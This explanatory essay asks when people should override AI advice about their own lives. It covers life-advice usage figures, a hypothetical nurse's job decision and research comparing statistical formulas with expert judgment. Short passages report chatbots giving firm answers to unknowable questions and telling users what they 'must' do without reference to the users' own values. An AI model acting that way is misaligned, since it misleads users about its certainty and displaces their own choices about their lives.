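# When people should override AI recommendations about their own lives

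## What it means to follow or override an AI recommendation

An AI recommendation about a person's own life is advice from a chatbot or similar system on a choice that the person must make and live with, such as whether to take a job, leave a partner, change a treatment or move savings. The person can follow the advice or override it by acting against it. Psychologists have long debated a similar choice. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared experts' judgment with the forecasts of simple formulas, and researchers have disputed ever since when an expert should overrule the formula. Most of that research concerns professionals who decide about other people, such as parole boards or psychiatrists. Someone who asks a chatbot about her own marriage is deciding for herself, knows a great deal that she hasn't told it, and has a strong claim to say what would count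 as a good outcome.

### How often people ask

The highest recent estimate, from an internal OpenAI document, is that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, attributes these figures to Kashmir Hill's report in the New York Times on November 29, 2026. Sky TG24 gives the same figures in *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026). An OpenAI employee gave the document to the newspaper, but the company has not published it, so outsiders do not know how its staff defined "life advice."

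Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published its method in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The study began with a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, and filtering for unique users left about 639,000. An automatic classifier then looked for people asking what they themselves should do in their personal lives ("Should I…?", "What do I do about…?") and left out requests for facts or general opinions. About 38,000 conversations qualified, roughly 6%. Health and wellness made up 27% of them, work and career 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Some people asked about high-stakes matters, including immigration routes, infant care, doses of medicine and credit card debt, and some said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

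The gap between 15% and 6% may exist because the two companies counted different things, not because ChatGPT's users want more advice than Claude's. A broader category gives a larger share. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) used OpenAI's public usage data and found that "practical guidance" made up 28.1% of consumer requests in September 2026, but that label also covers how-to questions, tutoring and fitness tips. Surveys count people instead of conversations. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that in February 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots, 20% used them for medical advice and 10% used them for emotional support or advice.

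Many people who consult a language model about what to do ask it to decide, rather than to give options or likely consequences. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found that among prompts about choosing an action, 44% in one public collection of chats and 45% in another asked for a decision. In the chat histories of 52 volunteers, each person's odds of asking for a decision rose by about a quarter a year, while the odds of asking for options fell by about a fifth. This group was small and included only people who already used chatbots for personal matters. People also seem to act on the advice they get. In a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), participants reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

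### Predictions, recommendations and hit rates

A *statistical prediction* comes from a fixed rule whose weights are derived from recorded outcomes. For a credit score, records of past borrowers determine how many points an applicant loses for a missed payment, and the same rule applies to every applicant. Older texts call such predictions "actuarial" and use "mechanical" for any fixed rule, wherever its weights come from. *Clinical judgment* is a prediction that a person makes by combining information in their head. The term comes from the clinic, but it also covers predictions by a loan officer, a football scout, or a friend who thinks a marriage will end.

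A source's *hit rate* is the share of its predictions that turn out correct. If an adviser predicts whether each of 200 people will still be in a new job two years later, and is right about 140 of them, the hit rate is 70%. Measuring it takes many cases and someone to check the outcomes.

A *recommendation* is advice to act, based on a prediction of what each option will bring and a view of which results are better. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls it the result of "a normative mapping from predictions to actions" and points out that one set of predictions can support many different recommendations. A hit rate therefore measures the accuracy of the predictions behind a recommendation, and the recommendation itself cannot have one until someone has decided what counts as a good result.

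A person *overrides* a recommendation when they consider it and then act against it. *Deference* means following a recommendation because of its source, without being persuaded by its reasons. Someone who checks the assistant's sums, finds them convincing and takes its advice is therefore not deferring to it.

### The nurse's case

In a hypothetical case, a 41-year-old nurse works on a cardiac ward in the town where she has lived for eleven years. A hospital in a city three hours away offers her a job that pays 20% more, and she has ten days to reply. She describes the offer to an AI assistant and asks what she should do.

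She tells the AI her current salary and the new one, her rent, and what a similar flat would cost in the city. She adds that she has a 13-year-old daughter, that her mother lives ten minutes away, and that night shifts have worn her out. She does not mention her colleagues, anything she knows about either hospital's plans, or why she applied for the post.

The assistant recommends that the nurse decline the offer. It predicts that higher rent would absorb most of the raise and leave her about $150 a month better off, that her daughter would need a year to settle, and that there is a 35% chance the nurse would regret the move within two years. It predicts that if she stays, her life will remain tiring but stable. The recommendation also depends on goals the assistant never states. It ranks steady money and nearness to family above professional growth, and treats a move that goes wrong as much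 worse than missing a good one. It compares two options, accepting and declining.

The 35% is neither a statistical prediction in the sense above, since no one fitted a rule to the records of nurses who moved, nor a clinical judgment, since no person made it. Much of the dispute over AI advice is about whether such a number deserves the trust that people give to a tested formula. Some outcomes may be impossible to predict. According to Faisal, OpenAI's model behavior team warned that ChatGPT gave firm replies to questions whose answers nobody could know, such as whether a user's former partner would come to love them again.

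### Three things to disagree with

A recommendation like the one the nurse received includes a list of options, a prediction for each option, and a ranking of the predicted results. She can accept any two of these and dispute the third.

Suppose she thinks the 35% prediction is too high because she lived in that city as a student and still has friends there. This is a claim about the world, so she can check it against evidence such as how other nurses fared after similar moves or how her daughter handled her last change of school. If she overrides the assistant for this reason, she is betting that she can forecast this case better than it can, and anyone's record on similar forecasts can help her judge that bet.

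A dispute over the ranking works differently. The nurse may accept every number and still say that she would rather risk a failed move than spend ten years wondering about it. No record of what happened to other nurses can refute her. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, set out the arithmetic for a choice between a safe action and a risky one. Call the cost of a missed good move *m*, the cost of a failed move *f*, and the probability that the move fails *p*. Accepting has an expected cost of *p* × *f*, and declining has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *m*. The two are equal when *p* reaches a threshold:

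*p\** = *m* / (*m* + *f*)

She should accept if the chance of failure is below the threshold and decline if it is above. If a failed move is three times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 1/4, so she should decline at a 35% chance of failure. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, and she should accept at 35%. The advice changes from declining to accepting once she counts a failed move as less than about 1.9 times as bad as a missed one. An apparent disagreement over facts may therefore be a disagreement over this ratio, which the assistant never asked her for.

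Predictions and goals sometimes overlap. "I would hate to live far from my mother" sounds like a statement of values, but it is partly a forecast of the nurse's own feelings, and people get such forecasts wrong. "I owe it to my mother to stay near" is a statement of obligation, with no forecast in it.

Some users defer to an AI on how to rank their goals as well as on what is likely to happen. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chats with language models, describes conversations in which the AI told people what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating and careers without referring to what they valued themselves. The users kept asking whether their choices were okay, answered "I'll do it," and frequently adopted the AI's standards as their own. A record of accurate forecasts can be a reason to defer to an AI's predictions about rents or regrets, but it has no obvious bearing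 on how much a career should count against a family.

The list of options is easy to overlook because the person asking the question often supplies it. The nurse asked about accepting and declining, and the assistant compared only those two options. She could also ask the city hospital for a six-month contract, or ask her present employer to take her off nights. Declining may well be better than accepting, but the advice may still be poor if one of these alternatives would be better than both. Asking for options, which Cheng and colleagues contrast with asking for a decision, at least gives such alternatives a chance to come up.

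### Overriding and its neighbors

A person can act against an AI recommendation without overriding it. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a paper on software that advises doctors, describes an override as a sequence in which the clinician reviews the recommendation, weighs it against what they know of the patient and the aim of treatment, and chooses to act differently. The paper cites a systematic review of computer alerts about medication, in which override rates ranged from 46% to 96% across studies. People often explain these rates by saying that constant alerts tire doctors out. A doctor who clicks away an alert unread has ignored it rather than overridden it, but a log that records only the click doesn't show the difference. Similarly, the nurse would be ignoring her assistant if she had signed the contract that morning and asked only out of curiosity.

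If she phones a former colleague who now works at the city hospital, she is getting a *second opinion*. She has not yet overridden the recommendation, and she may still decline after the call. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people mentioned that they had sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources.

She might also *delay* by asking the hospital for two more weeks. This keeps both options open only until the offer expires. If she lets the deadline pass without answering, she has in effect declined, as the assistant recommended, whether or not it persuaded her. If the assistant had recommended accepting, the same silence would have gone against its recommendation.

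Or she could *try the option on a small scale*, by taking a month's leave and working agency shifts in the city. This would test the prediction with much less disruption than moving her household. She would learn a fair amount about the work but very little about how her daughter would settle. Many choices, such as whether to have surgery, can't be tried this way.

Overriding a recommendation can have a downside separate from the merits of the choice. McLaughlin and Spiess add to their model a penalty for mistakes made against a recommendation. Suppose the nurse considers a failed move and a missed one equally bad. She would then accept the job if the chance of failure were below 50%, so she accepts at 35%. If a failed move would feel twice as bad because the assistant had warned her, her threshold falls to 1/3 and she declines at 35%, although she has learned nothing new about the city or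 the job.

Albright found a shift of this kind among bail judges in Kentucky. The judges already saw a predicted risk for each defendant. In June 2011 they also began to receive a recommendation not to require money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The predictions stayed the same, but the share of lenient decisions in those cases rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, a relative increase of about 50%. Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant got into trouble again. Unlike the judges, the nurse doesn't answer to voters, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to her case, though she may have to answer to a mother who remembers what the assistant said.

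She disagrees with the assistant's advice and may not be able to say why. She may know something the assistant doesn't, or she may just dislike the answer. When should she, or anyone else who has asked an AI about their own life, act on the disagreement?

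## How statistical prediction has compared with expert judgment since 1928

Since 1928, researchers have collected forecasts that psychiatrists, college counselors and doctors made about particular people, applied a fixed rule to the same people, and checked which forecasts came true. The results bear on how well the nurse can expect to predict how the move will turn out, compared with a calculated number, but not on how she ranks the outcomes.

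### Burgess's parole score

In 1926 prisoners in Illinois killed a deputy warden during an escape, and police searching his office found letters about the sale of paroles. The governor appointed a commission, and one of its members, the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, looked for a way to predict which men would keep the terms of their release. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) tells this history and describes the 21 factors in Burgess's score. Some were facts, such as a man's age and criminal record. Others, such as his "social type" (hobo, gangster, ne'er-do-well), were someone's impression of him. A man got one point for each factor in his favor, and his score was the total.

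Burgess studied 3,000 paroled men, 1,000 from each of three prisons. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reprints his table for 1,000 of them. The score separated the men sharply at the extremes, where 1.5% of the 68 men with 16 points or more violated parole, compared with 76% of the 25 men with four points or fewer. The largest group was in the middle, with 287 men who had seven to nine points, and 43.9% of them violated parole.

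Prison psychiatrists had also judged which men were likely to succeed, but accounts conflict on how they compared with the score. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that three psychiatrists were slightly better than the score at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports two psychiatrists, neither of whom beat the score at predicting either outcome.

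Burgess's table explains most of the conflict. It gives a violation rate for each band of points, so getting yes-or-no predictions from it requires choosing how many points count as a predicted success. Recht sets the cutoff at ten points. A cutoff of seven reproduces the figures in Meehl's 1954 book, which *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes at length.

| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
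|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Score, line at 7 points | 76% | 69% |
| Score, line at 10 points | 86% | 51% |

Both accounts of the score are therefore arithmetically correct, and choosing between them means deciding which mistakes matter more. A cutoff of ten points marks 397 men as likely violators, 195 of them wrongly, and misses 83 men who go on to violate parole. A cutoff of seven marks only 110 men, 34 of them wrongly, but misses 209 who go on to violate. A parole board faces the same trade-off as the nurse weighing a failed move against a missed one.

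The table also shows that the score added little for most men. Of the 1,000, 715 kept their parole, so predicting success for everybody would have been right 71.5% of the time. The score would have been right about 72% of the time with a cutoff of ten and 76% with a cutoff of seven. Later parole tables did no better by this standard. Schuessler describes a check of 22 of them by Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan, who found that using a table instead of the overall rate cut errors by 16% on average.

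Burgess's comparison was also rough. The psychiatrists could call a man doubtful instead of making a prediction, and nobody knows how often they did this, whereas the score covered every case. That could have favored the psychiatrists, but the score may have had an advantage too. Schuessler writes that Burgess gave points for categories of men whose violation rate was below average. If so, Burgess tested the score on the same men he had used to build it, and the results somewhat overstate its accuracy. Grove and Meehl say instead that expert opinion settled which factors were favorable.

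### What makes a comparison fair

*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl, later set out two conditions for a fair test. The expert and the rule must work from the same data about each case, although they may have learned from different cases. Researchers must also test the rule on cases that were not used to build it. With dozens of facts about each of a hundred men, some fact will correlate with success by chance. A rule fitted to those men will include that fact and look accurate, but it will be less accurate on the next hundred.

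Grove and Meehl add that the expert and the rule must predict for the same people, and that the expert can't skip the hard cases. They accept studies in which the expert had more information than the rule. If the expert does better in such a study, nobody can tell whether the reason was better judgment or the extra information, but the extra information can't explain a loss or a tie.

*Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (Burgess, 1936) reported that Illinois began to use parole prediction in 1933, which gave researchers new cases to test. The results were mixed. Michael Hakeem tested a 1938 version of the table on 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, and found that they violated parole less often than predicted at every score level. According to Schuessler, violation rates had fallen, but the table still used the old ones. Ohlin found the same fault in a sample of 8,013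 men and proposed revising the table every year.

One of the Illinois studies compared predictions by prisoners' acquaintances with the score. Ferris Laune, the state's first prison actuary, believed that people who knew a man well would notice things missing from his file, so in 1934 he collected fellow inmates' hunches about the prospects of 150 prisoners. By 1950 researchers could check the hunches for 110 of them. The hunches had done slightly worse than Burgess's method, and neither had done much better than the overall rate. These inmates had lived alongside the men they rated, so their position was more like the nurse's than that of a psychiatrist reading a file, but they were still forecasting other people's lives.

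### Meehl's counts of 1954 and 1957

Most of the other early studies came from colleges and mental hospitals. At the University of Minnesota in 1939, Theodore Sarbin had a clerk predict the first-term grades of 162 new students by putting their high school rank and an aptitude score into an equation fitted to an earlier class. Five counselors, four of them with doctorates, predicted the same grades. They had the same two numbers, along with other test scores, an eight-page form about each student's life and an interview. The extra information did not make them more accurate than the equation. For women, the correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.69 for the counselors and 0.70 for the equation. For men, it was 0.35 and 0.45. In 1954 Meehl saw no significant difference between the methods, but he and Grove later called the gap for men significant.

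Phyllis Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia produced a much wider gap. Her scale combined 30 ratings of a patient's history and mental state, which she weighted by judgment, drawing on earlier research. Psychiatric staff made their forecasts at a conference before treatment began. In the hit rates that Grove and Meehl reprint, the scale was more accurate for all five grades of outcome, from full remission to no improvement. Across the 343 patients, it was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. The hospital's staff also judged the outcomes, which, if anything, probably raised the psychiatrists' hit rates.

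At Harvard in 1936, three members of the freshman dean's office and a formula predicted students' grades about equally well. Each made predictions for 100 students, and all four sets of predictions correlated with the actual grades at between 0.6 and 0.7. The formula ranked second, behind one of the officials, but the difference was too small to mean much in a sample of that size.

Meehl's 1954 book gathered between 16 and 20 studies comparing statistical prediction with clinical judgment, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the statistical prediction was about as good as the clinical judgment or better. A later critic found that the exception's researchers had inflated their statistics, and Grove and Meehl score it as a tie. Meehl acknowledged the limits of this evidence. Nearly all the predictions were about success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis,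 and some studies had tested an equation on the same data used to produce it. Only five reported results for individual clinicians, so nobody could say whether a few clinicians were reliably good or just lucky.

Three years later, in *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), he counted 27 studies. The formula was more accurate than the clinicians in 17 and tied with them in the other ten.

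Grove and Meehl would count the ties in the formula's favor, because a formula usually costs less than an expert. That is a good argument for a hospital that pays its psychologists by the hour, but a weaker one for the nurse, who can think about her own life for free and may want to do so anyway. For her, a tie means only that accuracy is no reason to prefer either method.

### Goldberg's judges and Einhorn's pathologists

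The best-known single comparison used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire of several hundred true-or-false statements that scores patients on a set of scales. Psychologists plotted the scores as a profile and claimed some skill in reading it. Lewis Goldberg chose the common diagnostic question of whether a profile belonged to a patient with a psychosis, such as schizophrenia, or a neurosis, a milder disorder in which the patient stays in touch with reality.

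Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe how Goldberg used earlier cases to find a simple rule that worked well. The rule was to add the scores on three scales, subtract the scores on two others, and classify the patient as psychotic if the result was 45 or more. He then gave 861 new profiles from seven hospitals and clinics to 29 judges, who ranged from people with little experience of the test to psychologists who had used it for years. On average, the judges classified about 62% of the profiles correctly. The best judge classified about 67% correctly, and the rule about 70%. The rule therefore got about 70 more profiles right than the average judge and about 25 more than the best one.

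In three of the seven settings the rule and the judges did about equally well, and the rule's lead came from the other four. Grove and Meehl point out that Goldberg had also tried a very large number of ways to combine the scales. The best of many formulas always looks good on the cases used to select it, so it matters that the 861 profiles were new. A subtler weakness is that the rule was scored against the psychiatrists' final diagnoses, which were made after more contact with the patients but were presumably sometimes wrong.

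Leonard Rorer and Goldberg then tested whether the judges merely lacked practice. They gave judges packets of profiles with the correct diagnosis on the back, so they could check each answer immediately. Clinicians seldom get feedback this quick or clear. After about 4,000 practice judgments, no judge had reached the rule's 70%, and showing some of them the rule's answers brought only modest gains. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg also used the 29 judges' answers to examine when a formula that imitates a judge predicts better than the judge does, which is one clue to why formulas predict better than experts.

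Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system that was then usually fatal, shows more exactly where the experts went wrong. Three pathologists, one of them an international authority, examined biopsy slides from 193 patients. They rated each slide on nine features they considered important, then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients had since died, so Einhorn knew how long each had lived. The overall ratings had almost no relation to survival. But formulas that Einhorn fitted to the nine separate ratings for the first 100 patients predicted survival modestly well for the other 93. The pathologists had recorded useful information about each feature but failed to use it when they combined their observations into an overall rating.

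Meehl had come across the same pattern in social work. Skilled readers of case files rated specific features of a client's first interview, and a crude index of those ratings predicted the client's later progress, with a correlation of 0.52 in 47 new cases. When the same readers predicted progress directly, their forecasts were worthless, and they disagreed with one another. These two studies suggest having people judge the separate factors and a formula combine them, an option that is easy to miss when counting how often each method won. The nurse may be the best available judge of how tired she is, how her daughter handles change and how much help her mother will need, and still be poor at combining those judgments into a single forecast.

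### Two meta-analyses

A *meta-analysis* pools the results of many studies by putting them on a common scale. William Grove and four colleagues published the broadest one on this question, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). They searched for every English-language study since the 1920s that had compared human and mechanical predictions about health or behavior, and found 136, with 617 comparisons. The human forecasters included doctors, social workers, parole boards and admissions committees. The mechanical methods ranged from a cutoff on one test score to early forms of artificial intelligence. The researchers used the median difference within each study as its result, so that a study with dozens of comparisons would not outweigh the others.

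Statistical rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. In Grove and Meehl's summary, 64 studies favored the rule, 64 were about even and eight favored the expert. How lopsided this looks depends on how the ties are counted, since the rule did at least as well as the expert in 94% of the studies and the expert did at least as well as the rule in 53%.

A study counted as a tie could still have found a real difference. Recht describes ties as studies in which the two methods were within about five percentage points of each other. Grove and Meehl describe a looser threshold. They counted a win only when the gap was at least as large as that between hit rates of 50% and 60%, so a rule that was right 58% of the time against an expert's 50% would have counted as a tie, as would the reverse. Recht adds that the rules won more often than the experts did, and that their wins were more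 often by a wide margin.

The eight studies that favored clinicians had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find a field where experts reliably did better, but they found none. They attributed the eight results to chance and to the extra information clinicians often had. In most of the 136 studies, the clinician had all the information the rule used and more, and the rule never had more than the clinician. This extra information may also help explain some of the ties.

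Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published the other large synthesis in 2006, as part of *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*. They focused on counselors and psychologists and on strictly statistical rules. In their most stringent sample of 48 comparisons, statistical prediction was 13% more accurate than clinical judgment. If that is a relative gain, as the wording suggests, it would raise a hit rate of 60% to about 68%, not to 73%. Recht reports the spread of the results.

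| Count | Favored the rule | About even | Favored the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meehl, 1957 (27 studies) | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| Grove and colleagues, 2000 (136 studies) | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006 (48 comparisons) | 52% | 38% | 10% |

Both meta-analyses found that statistical prediction was more accurate than expert judgment on average, but they differ on how consistent its advantage is. Grove and his colleagues found it regardless of the task, the type of expert or the kind of data. Ægisdóttir and her colleagues found that accuracy varied with what was being predicted, where the data came from, which kind of formula the researchers used and how much information each side had. An average gain of 10% or 13% is therefore a reasonable first guess for a new kind of prediction, but the actual gain may differ.

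The gain from using a statistical rule is also modest for someone who makes few decisions. If an expert is right 60% of the time and a rule 66%, a parole board with 1,000 cases a year would make about 60 fewer mistakes a year by using the rule. A person who makes ten large decisions in a lifetime would avoid, on average, less than one mistake.

### Comparisons since 2013

In his 2025 review, Recht still based the case for statistical prediction on these two meta-analyses. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an assessment of Meehl's work, concluded that his reading of the evidence "has stood up extremely well." Newer studies have mostly compared statistical prediction with expert judgment in particular fields, and their results are less uniform.

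Hiring is the closest of these fields to the nurse's problem. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues pooled studies of hiring and college admissions in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013). When experts combined test scores, interview ratings and other information in their heads, the correlation between their judgments and later job performance was 0.28, compared with 0.44 when a formula combined the information. The experts were less accurate than the formula even when they knew the job and the organization well. Both correlations leave most of the variation in performance unexplained, and they measure how well workers suited their employers, not whether the workers were glad to have taken the job.

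In medicine, as with Burgess's parolees, the choice of threshold affects the comparison. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* compares rules for detecting particular diseases with doctors' own judgment, and attributes the differences mainly to where each drew the line between sick and well. A doctor who sends more patients for tests will miss fewer illnesses but raise more false alarms. The review concludes that the better method for a given disease depends on the benefit of a correct diagnosis and the harm of a wrong one. Comparing hit rates alone would count a missed illness and a false alarm equally.

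The largest recent claims concern bail. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that if a machine-learning rule chose which defendants to hold before trial, courts could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no rise in crime. Stevenson and Cox observe that studies of courts that adopted risk scores have not found dramatic gains, perhaps partly because judges don't always follow the scores. Calculations like Kleinberg's also lack some outcomes, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Burgess had the same problem, since his table covers only men whom the board had already chosen to parole. People who look back on their own choices have it too. If the nurse stays where she is, she will find out whether she likes staying but never learn how the move would have gone.

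### Were the contests rigged against the experts?

Clinicians objected to this research from the start. One objection, among three that Dawes, Faust and Meehl answer, is that the tasks were artificial, and that sorting questionnaire profiles in a laboratory is little evidence of what a clinician does with a patient. They reply that many of the studies used judgments that practitioners routinely make and claim a special ability to make, such as Goldberg's task of distinguishing neurosis from psychosis. The older studies support this reply, since Wittman's psychiatrists were making forecasts about their own hospital's patients at a regular conference, and Sarbin's counselors advised students for a living. The reply is weaker for judgments that no profession makes routinely, such as whether a particular nurse will regret moving to a particular city.

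Clinicians' experience turned out to matter little. Others had objected that the judges were too inexperienced to represent clinical judgment at its best, and some were. Dawes, Faust and Meehl cite a study by Dano Leli and Susan Filskov on detecting brain impairment from intelligence tests. A rule correctly identified 83% of new cases, while inexperienced clinicians identified 63% and experienced ones 58%. Grove and Meehl report that across the 136 studies in the larger meta-analysis, neither years of practice nor professional training made a real difference to how clinicians fared against the rule.

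Experts might still do well if they could tell which of their judgments to trust. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* pooled 36 studies in which 1,485 clinicians had rated their confidence in their judgments. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.15, which is higher than earlier writers had assumed but far too weak for clinicians to treat confidence as proof of accuracy. Meehl advised clinicians who felt surer than usual to keep count of how such cases turned out.

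The remaining objection, that researchers denied clinicians the interview, their best source of information, applies only to some studies. In others, clinicians interviewed the people they were judging and gained nothing by it. Meehl's book describes a study by Melton in which 14 counselors each predicted students' grades right after talking with them for 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven were less accurate than an equation with two variables, the other three were not significantly more accurate, and as a group the counselors overestimated the grades. Grove and his colleagues found that, across all the studies they collected, clinicians did worse relative to the statistical rules when the evidence included an interview.

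## Why formulas win, and what that result assumes

Experts such as Einhorn's pathologists recorded useful facts but lost accuracy when they combined them. This is partly because people combine the same facts differently on different days, while a formula gives the same answer every time.

### Formulas that copy a judge

Goldberg tried to measure how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy. A clinician "has his days," he wrote, and boredom, tiredness or illness can lead him to rate the same profile differently the second time he sees it. For each of the 29 psychologists who had read the 861 questionnaire profiles, Goldberg fitted a formula that added up the 11 test scores, weighted to reproduce that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. He did not use the patients' diagnoses to fit the formulas, so a formula could not contain any knowledge of them that the psychologist lacked.

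In 25 of the 29 cases, the copy predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist it imitated. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the copies. When Goldberg built the copies from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

A weighted sum that copies clinicians' judgments leaves out patterns, such as a high score that matters only when another score is low. Leaving them out could have made the predictions worse, since clinicians believed that a profile's meaning lay in these patterns, but they seem to have carried little information. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) divides expert judgments into random variation, a part that a weighted sum can reproduce, and a consistent remainder that might be intuition.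 In the research it reviews, only the weighted-sum part was related to what happened.

Averaging several people's judgments also removes noise. The mean of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated with the diagnosis at 0.35, which was better than the typical copy, and fitting a formula to the mean didn't improve on it. The nurse could try something similar by estimating her chance of regret on several different days and averaging the estimates, although this won't correct a mistake she makes every time.

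Inconsistency explains only a small part of the psychologists' disadvantage. Goldberg's simple diagnostic rule had a correlation of 0.44, which was 0.16 higher than the typical psychologist's. Replacing that psychologist with a perfectly consistent copy closed only 0.03 of the gap. Most of the rest must come from the weights the psychologists used.

### Equal weights

A formula doesn't need precise weights to beat an expert. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes how Dawes and his colleague Corrigan tested formulas with random weights. They decided only whether each fact should count for or against the outcome, then drew 10,000 sets of weights for each task. They also tried weighting every fact equally. In both cases they first put the facts on a common scale, because adding a test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would make the grades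 almost irrelevant.

The table gives the correlation between each kind of prediction and the outcome. "Fitted weights" are weights that researchers derived from some recorded outcomes and tested on others.

| Task | Average judge | Copy of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
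| Graduate grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Artificial task with ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every task in the table, and beat the fitted weights in three of the four tasks that allow a comparison. In most of the tasks, random weights also did as well as the copies of judges or better, which changes the meaning of Goldberg's result. He thought that a copy preserved a judge's expertise and removed the noise. The judges' expertise apparently lay in knowing which facts mattered and in which direction, and their sense of how much each one mattered added little.

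Dawes explains why weights matter so little. Suppose two facts are unrelated. A score that counts the first fact double has a correlation of 0.80 with a score that counts the second fact double, so the two scores rank people in much the same order. If the facts tend to go together, as grades and test scores do, the correlation between the two scores is even higher. It rises to 0.93 when the facts have a correlation of 0.5.

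The two scores agree less when the facts are negatively correlated. If the correlation between the facts is −0.5, the scores correlate at only 0.50. Many personal choices involve such tradeoffs. For example, a job with better pay may also have longer hours or be farther from family. Someone comparing such jobs can't count on equal weights to give nearly the same answer as the right weights.

Fitted weights also need a lot of data. Dawes estimates that they need 15 to 20 past cases for each fact before they predict new cases better than equal weights do, so a formula with ten facts would need 150 to 200. Equal weights need no past cases, so they suit questions on which nobody has kept records.

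Dawes tried the method on marriage after a doctor asked him whether a formula could predict how well the doctor and his wife got along. His formula subtracted the rate of arguments from the rate of lovemaking. Among 42 couples who had kept count, only two of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did. The difference correlated with ratings of happiness at 0.40 in a study of 27 people in Oregon and at 0.81 among 28 couples in Texas. The Texas participants rated their happiness after keeping count, which may have influenced the ratings, and one of them decided to divorce after seeing the numbers. A person asking about leaving wants to know whether either partner would be happier apart, but the formula only estimates how happy the couple is now.

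### Feedback and simple rules

Experts might learn better weights if they knew how their predictions turned out, but they seldom find out. Dawes and colleagues ask how many clinical psychologists check their forecasts against clients' lives years later, or keep records to avoid misremembering what they predicted. Some predictions also help cause the outcomes they predict. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a poor tip from one table, serves it less attentively and gets a poor tip.

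Agreement from colleagues is no substitute for feedback on outcomes. In Pennsylvania in 1977 and 1978, the parole board followed its interviewers' recommendations in all but one of 743 cases. The interviewers also rated each prisoner's prospects and risk of new crimes, but none of these ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with how the parolees did over the next year. A formula using the type of offense, past convictions and breaches of prison rules reached 0.22, which is still weak. Better feedback might not have brought the interviewers up to the formula's level, since Goldberg's judges never matched his rule even with feedback.

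When checked against actual outcomes, very simple rules can do about as well as complex ones. *From Meehl to Fast and Frugal Heuristics (and Back)* (Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues, 2008) describes a rule for deciding whether a young child with pneumonia needs macrolide antibiotics. The doctor prescribes them only if the child has had a fever for more than two days and is over three years old. This rule identified 72% of the children at high risk of the relevant infection, compared with 75% for a scoring system based on logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Another simple rule, a short list of questions, was more accurate than logistic regression at deciding which patients should go to a coronary care unit.

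A related rule, called Take The Best, compares two options on the most informative fact and ignores everything else unless they tie on it. Someone guessing whether Nuremberg or Leipzig is larger might first ask which has a university. Both do, so the next question might be which has a major soccer team. Katsikopoulos and colleagues give conditions under which this works well:

- If each fact carries more weight than all the later ones together, no weighted sum can be more accurate.
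- If only a few facts are available, the rule tends to beat equal weights.
- The person must have the facts in roughly the right order, which usually takes good feedback or advice from someone who has had it.

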